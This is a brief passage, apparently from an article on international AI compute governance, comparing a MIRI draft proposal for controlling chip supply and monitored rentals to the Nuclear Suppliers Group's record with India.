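Suppliers would also have to refuse to supply countries that stayed out of the regime, which the NSG failed to do with India. The MIRI draft would still let non-members rent chips in member countries, with their use monitored. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban such rentals if necessary.
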